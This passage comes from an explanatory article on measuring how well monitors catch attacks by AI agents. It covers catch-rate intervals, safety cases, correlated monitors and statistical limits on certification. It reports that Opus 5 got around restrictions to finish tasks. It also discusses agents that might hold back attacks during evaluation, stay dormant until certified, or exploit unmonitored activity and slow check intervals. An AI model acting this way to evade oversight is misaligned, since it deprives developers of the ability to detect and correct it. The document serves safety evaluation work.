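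These incidents differ from the side tasks in most control evaluations. Anthropic describes Opus 5's attempts to get around restrictions as aimed at finishing the user's task, not at a goal of the model's own. A monitor tested on deliberate sabotage could have a higher or lower catch rate on behaviour like this, and only an audit of real activity would show which.

Mohl and colleagues found few clear flaws in their natural transcripts, so they created some by giving agents the solution to a task. The agents often still did the work in good faith, and the transcripts rarely contained clear signs that they had the answer. When the experimenters told agents to reveal that they had it, the scanners flagged almost every case. A catch rate based on those cases would have been far too high for natural ones.

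Developers don't know which real sessions contain attacks, and each situation occurs only once. If the monitor misses an incident, a developer can't tell whether the agent happened to act less conspicuously than usual or whether the monitor would fail every time in that situation. An audit can still give a valid interval for the catch rate over all sessions, as long as the analyst groups sessions that share a user or a codebase.

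Developers can get repeated runs by restarting the agent from saved sessions. Anthropic's behavioural tests of Opus 5 included 163 scenarios that began with real internal sessions, chosen because they gave the model good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. Those tests measured how the model behaved, not whether a monitor caught it. A control team could start from similar sessions, instruct the agent to attack, and run each one several times. The attacks would be instructed, but the surrounding work would be real, and the team would know which trajectories the monitor should flag.

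## What a safety case can claim from a measured catch rate

A developer needs more than a catch rate to decide whether an agent may work on the company's own code. The decision can rest on an argument called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) ties a safety case to a particular setting, so a case for one use of an agent does not automatically cover another. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments, which would ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system.

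A catch rate is only evidence, so a safety case also needs an argument linking it to the conclusion. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with those in industries such as aerospace, and criticise one AI framework for backing a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two. The argument from a catch rate to a safety conclusion has several steps, each with its own uncertainty.

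### From the test to the deployed agent

The table uses the earlier example of 40 tasks with five attacks on each.

| Step in the argument | What could be wrong | What would reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| From 200 attack trajectories to the catch rate on the 40 tasks | Agent and monitor sampling | More trajectories per task, repeated scoring |
| From the 40 tasks to the task population | Between-task variance, an unrepresentative mix | More tasks, drawn at random |
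| From the test threshold to the deployed one | Few honest trajectories, changes in honest work | More and newer honest trajectories |
| From instructed attacks to the attacks the agent could make | Weak attacks in the test | Better red-teaming |
| From the test environment to the real workplace | Different tools, new versions of the agent or monitor, unmonitored activity | Tests in the real setting |
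| From a flag to prevented harm | Late alerts, discarded flags, reviewers' mistakes | Drills that include the response |
| From misses per attempt to total harm | Unknown number of attempts | Evidence on how often the agent attacks |

An interval for the catch rate covers at most the first three steps. The later steps can lower the result a lot even if each looks reliable. Suppose the lower limit for the catch rate is 82.9%, the monitor covers 95% of the agent's activity, and staff respond in time to 90% of flagged attacks. The safeguards then stop 0.829 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 70.9% of attacks, and 29.1% get through. If all three figures are the lower ends of 95% intervals, each has a 2.5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high could be as high as 7.5%. This calculation also assumes that attacks are no more common in unmonitored activity than elsewhere, which would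 be false if the agent knew where the monitor was absent.

Independent evaluators working inside a company could check the steps separately. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes such work and sets out six claims about a developer's monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect an agent that went rogue inside the company, and that the monitors are trustworthy. A catch rate is evidence only about detection. A monitor that catches 99% of test attacks gives little protection if it doesn't run on half of the company's agents.

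The value of a flag also depends on how soon it comes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes on its frontier training runs and internal coding agents. Checks at that interval may be frequent enough to stop an attack that takes hours, but not one that takes a minute.

### What OpenAI asks of monitoring

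OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

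The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend a live monitoring system with high recall (a high catch rate), priority alerts to a person on call, and an automatic pause before the agent does harm. They also recommend tamper-proof storage of agent transcripts. The article mentions no minimum recall, number of test attacks or confidence level. Without these, two developers could both claim high recall on very different evidence. The guidelines cover only training, so a developer could not use them alone to justify deployment.

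In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three ways of evaluating the monitors: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-teaming.

The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, partly to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developer. Apollo plans to publish its methods and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

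### Lower limits for the 40-task example

In the 40-task example, the monitor catches 90% of attacks, so it misses 100 in every 1,000 attempts. The next table gives the lower end of the 95% interval under different analyses and designs, assuming an observed rate of 90% and an ICC of 0.48. The first pair of figures uses the normal approximation and the second uses the Wilson interval, with the number of trajectories divided by the design effect.

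| Analysis or design | Lower limit, normal | Misses per 1,000 | Lower limit, Wilson | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five trajectories per task, pooled | 85.8% | 142 | 85.1% | 149 |
| Five per task, clustered | 82.9% | 171 | 80.6% | 194 |
| One per task | 80.7% | 193 | 76.9% | 231 |
| Unlimited per task | 83.6% | 164 | 81.7% | 183 |

The normal limits are rough because a rate of 90% on 40 tasks is too close to 100% for the approximation to work well. They differ most from the exact limits when there is one trajectory per task. In that case, the exact interval for 36 catches in 40 attempts starts at 76.3%, which allows up to 237 misses per 1,000 attempts, compared with 193 under the normal approximation.

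Pooling lets the developer claim 29 fewer misses per 1,000 than the clustered analysis does from the same data, but the pooled lower limit on the catch rate is too high for the task population. For the 40 tasks alone, the normal lower limit is 87.0%, or at most 130 misses per 1,000. A developer could use that figure if the deployed agent will do only those 40 tasks, which is unlikely.

An upper limit of 171 misses per 1,000 applies to the long-run average, so a particular set of 1,000 attempts could include more. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the monitor's long-run miss rate is within the limit. As *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* explains for similar certificates, the guarantee restricts how often a system with a high failure rate would pass the test. It doesn't give the probability that the system that passed is safe.

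The catch rate's denominator is attempts, not runs. If the agent attacks in one run in 10,000, it would take about ten million runs to produce 1,000 attempts. But a few attempts can cause serious harm. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one escapes detection is 65% at a catch rate of 90%, and 85% at 82.9%.

### How many trajectories a claim needs

Evaluators can work backwards from the claim they want to make to the size of the evaluation. In the simplest plan, they fix the number of attacks in advance and make the claim only if the monitor catches every one. The exact bound for no misses gives the number of independent trajectories. (These are one-sided 95% bounds. With 2.5% error on one side, as in the previous table, the numbers for 95% and 99% would be 72 and 368.)

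| Claim about the catch rate | Independent trajectories, all caught | Five trajectories per task, all caught |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 85 (17 tasks) |
| Above 95% | 59 | 175 (35 tasks) |
| Above 99% | 299 | 875 (175 tasks) |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 8,750 (1,750 tasks) |

The last column multiplies the number of independent trajectories by the example's design effect of 2.92 and rounds up to whole tasks. It is reliable only if the assumed ICC is accurate. Evaluators who can't justify an ICC should run one trajectory on each of 59 or 299 separate tasks. That takes fewer agent runs, and the bound then needs no assumption about clustering. Running five attacks per task makes sense mainly when tasks are hard to build, because 35 tasks may then be enough instead of 59.

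A good monitor will often fail a test of 59 attacks that allows no misses. If its true catch rate is 99%, it has only a 55% chance of catching all 59. The evaluators could instead plan 181 attacks on separate tasks and allow up to four misses. Passing that test would also support a claim that the catch rate is above 95%, and the same monitor would have a 96% chance of passing. As with any exact bound, the evaluators have to set the number of attacks and the number of allowed misses beforehand.

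If the observed rate stays at 90%, more data can only move the lower limit closer to 90%. With five attacks per task and an ICC of 0.48, it would take about 81 tasks to support a claim that the catch rate is at least 85%, and about 505 to support a claim of at least 88%.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance* uses a likelihood-ratio rule that lets evaluators stop testing as soon as they have enough evidence. They can apply the same rule to a monitor.

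1. Choose a reference miss rate p₀, a higher miss rate q that the test should exclude, and an acceptable chance β of wrongly certifying a monitor whose miss rate is q or more.
2. Start a running total at zero. For every catch, add ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − q)].
3. For every miss, subtract ln(q/p₀).
4. Certify the monitor when the total reaches ln(1/β).

With p₀ = 2%, q = 5% and β = 5%, a catch adds 0.031 to the running total, a miss subtracts 0.916, and the target is 3.00. With no misses, the evaluators can stop after 97 attacks, and a single miss raises that to 127. Testing a monitor that truly misses 2% of attacks would take about 250 attacks on average. The fixed plan with 59 attacks is shorter, but the same monitor would have only a 30% chance of passing it.

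Passing this test shows that the miss rate is below 5%, not that it is 2%. For example, a monitor that misses 3.2% of attacks would almost certainly pass eventually if the evaluators could keep testing without limit. The guarantee also requires that a monitor whose miss rate is 5% or higher has at least a 5% chance of missing each new attack, regardless of the earlier results. Repeated attacks on the same few tasks can violate this condition, so each attack should use a new task.

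Any test needs many attacks when the monitor's true miss rate is just below the limit being claimed. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks and the evaluators want a 95% chance of certifying it, with a 5% error rate. They need at least 159 attacks on average to show that its miss rate is below 10%, and at least 2,800 to show that it is below 6%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* gives an example with stricter error limits and an event rate of 45%, where ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,942 trials on average. The budget in that example is 40 trials.

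Dividing the evaluation among several kinds of work weakens the claim about each. If evaluators run one attack on each of 200 tasks and the monitor catches them all, the 95% upper bound on the overall miss rate is 1.5%. If those tasks come from five workplaces, 40 from each, and the evaluators want 95% confidence that all five bounds hold together, the bound for each workplace is 10.9%.

### The worst of 40 tasks

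An average can hide a task on which the monitor usually fails, so a developer may want to make a claim about the worst task. The lowest observed rate is a poor guide to it. Suppose the monitor's true catch rate is 90% on every one of the 40 tasks. With five attacks, any one task has an 8.1% chance of showing three or fewer catches. The chance that at least one of the 40 does is

1 − (1 − 0.081)^40 = 97%.

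The worst task's measured catch rate will therefore almost always be 60% or less, even though the monitor is equally good on every task. It has a 29% chance of being 40% or less.

A weak task can also look strong. A task with a true catch rate of 50% has a 19% chance of showing four or five catches in five runs. If the other 39 tasks all have true catch rates of 90%, the weak task will have the lowest observed rate, with no ties, only 42% of the time.

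Evaluators can use the original runs to select tasks where the monitor may have a low catch rate, then measure the catch rate on those tasks with new runs only. Rerunning every task with three or fewer catches would be safer than rerunning only the task with the fewest. In this example, this rule would select about four tasks on average, with an 81% chance of including the weak task. With 50 new attacks per selected task, evaluators could easily distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 90% one.

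New runs on the selected tasks still do not prove that the catch rate is above some minimum on every task. To claim that it is above 90% on all 40 tasks, the evaluators could require 29 catches out of 29 on each, or 1,160 attacks in total. This needs no correction for the number of tasks, because if the rate on any task were 90% or lower, that task alone would have at most a 5% chance of passing. But a monitor with a true rate of 99% on every task would have only roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing on all 40.

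A claim about the worst task in the population is even harder to support, because the evaluators may not have tested that task. Even if they knew for certain that the monitor was not weak on any of 40 randomly drawn tasks, it could still be weak on up to 7.2% of the population, at 95% confidence.

### Monitors that miss the same attacks

Developers often combine monitors, on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If they miss the same attacks, both still miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation r between the two monitors' misses, the probability that both miss is

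m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)].

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

In the earlier comparison on 200 tasks, one monitor missed 20 attacks (10%) and the other missed 30 (15%). Multiplying these rates predicts that both monitors would miss the same three attacks, but they both missed 15. Their combined miss rate is therefore estimated at 7.5%, with a Wilson interval from 4.6% to 12.0%. A safety case could claim that the pair catches at least 88% of attacks, not the 98.5% implied by multiplying the miss rates.

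Differences between tasks are enough to make two monitors' misses correlated. Suppose two monitors have the same catch rate as each other on every task, and their misses are independent within each task. If the average catch rate is 90% and the ICC is 0.48, 5.3% of attacks escape both monitors, compared with 1% if their misses were independent across all attacks. The 4.3-point difference is the between-task variance in catch rate. Evaluators should therefore run both monitors on the same trajectories and count the attacks that escape both.

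It is worth checking whether a second monitor has the same blind spots as the first, because monitoring can use substantial compute. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the activity it covered. A second monitor with the same blind spots could add that much again while catching little that the first one misses.

The same problem arises when an agent makes repeated attempts against a single monitor. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five of an agent's attacks is 1 in 100,000. If all five attacks are on one randomly chosen task, and catch rates vary across tasks following a beta distribution with an ICC of 0.48, the chance is 2.2%.

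When a later layer reviews only what earlier layers flagged, an attack is caught only if every layer flags it. If the first layer flags 95% of attacks and the second confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%, which is less than either rate. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's first layer also forwards a random 5% of the activity it did not flag. This sample catches few of the attacks the first layer missed, but each one found in it represents about 20 missed attacks.

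### Errors that more runs do not reduce

Sampling error may be a minor problem compared with weak attacks. In the 40-task example, allowing for sampling error lowers the claimed catch rate from 90% to 82.9%. If the evaluators' attacks were weak and a better attack policy would have reduced the catch rate to 70%, the error from poor elicitation is nearly three times as large. More runs of the weak policy would narrow the interval but would not correct that error.

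Changed conditions can matter as much. When Olmo and colleagues used results from one test environment to predict safety in another, their predictions were typically off by 10.1 points. A developer may also update the agent or the monitor after the evaluation. Feakins and colleagues argue that evidence from a single stage of a system's life can't make it safe to deploy. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

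Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, because there is no mature science of risk assessment. Safety cases will therefore probably rest on unprincipled judgements, and because companies are under pressure to continue, those judgements could lead them to approve dangerous deployments. This objection applies most to the later steps in the argument, such as estimating how strong a future attack could be.

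*Limits of Statistical Assurance* proves that no test can rule out an adversary that stays inactive until certification. Until then, the evaluators see exactly what they would see from an unattacked system, so any test must pass the attacked system just as often. The adversary may be outside the model, with access to what the agent reads. The proof assumes that the adversary can observe the certification, that the evaluators can't revoke it, and that nobody inspects the work that follows.

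Let H be the number of uninspected tasks after certification, p the rate of harmful events in an unattacked system, v the higher rate once the adversary is active, and γ the largest acceptable chance of refusing to certify an unattacked system. The expected number of extra harmful events is then at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ).

Suppose a system performs 1,000 uninspected tasks after certification, and the adversary's activation raises the share of tasks that cause harm from 1% to 50%. If the test has a 95% chance of certifying an unattacked system, the formula gives 0.95 × (0.50 − 0.01) × 1,000, or about 466 extra harmful events. The number of test trajectories doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test can lower the figure only by refusing to certify more unattacked systems. Delaying certification doesn't help if the same number of uninspected tasks follows it.

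Control evaluations avoid part of this problem because the evaluators order the attack instead of waiting for the agent to reveal a hidden intention. But an agent could hold back its most effective attacks during the evaluation. The interval would then be valid for the attacks in the test but too optimistic for deployment. OpenAI's training guidelines partly address this. In them, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that would block further progress.

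*Limits of Statistical Assurance* shows that evaluators can limit excess harm after certification if they keep observing outcomes and can permanently revoke the certificate. With a revocation rule designed for a range of attack rates, the limit on excess harm grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of tasks, apart from logarithmic factors. A deployment with 100 times as many tasks would then have a limit about ten times as high. A rule designed around a single attack rate doesn't always give this protection. Revocation also reduces the number of tasks the system completes.

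This guarantee requires trustworthy records of the outcomes, which a monitor's own log can't provide. The developer would need another source, such as audits of unflagged transcripts or direct checks for damage.

### Why the claim still needs an interval

A catch rate reported without an interval is not enough to support a numerical claim in a safety case, even if the attacks were as strong as possible and the test environment matched the deployment. A monitor that catches nine of ten attacks and one that catches 1,800 of 2,000 both have an observed rate of 90%. But if the attacks are independent, the first result is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, and the second only with rates above about 88.6%. A developer who reports only the 90% has therefore not shown that the true rate is even above 60%.

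Evaluators also need intervals to find the larger errors. Suppose a new attack policy lowers the observed catch rate from 90% to 80%. With ten independent attacks under each policy, the difference has a standard error of 15.8 percentage points, so the drop may be due to chance. Red teams that ignore sampling error may discard a stronger attack, or spend weeks refining one that is no better than the last.

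In the 40-task example, the critics are right that once the developer has a reasonable interval, building new tasks or improving the attacks is a better use of time than adding runs. Unlimited runs on the same tasks would raise the lower limit by only 0.7 points, from 82.9% to 83.6%.

The developer can state the remaining doubts as explicit assumptions. Suppose the red team judges that a stronger attacker could lower the catch rate by up to 15 percentage points. Subtracting this from 82.9% gives 67.9%, or 321 misses per 1,000 attempts. Because the 15 points are a judgement, the result no longer has 95% statistical confidence. But a reviewer who thinks 30 points is more realistic can recalculate the claim as 52.9%, or 471 misses per 1,000.
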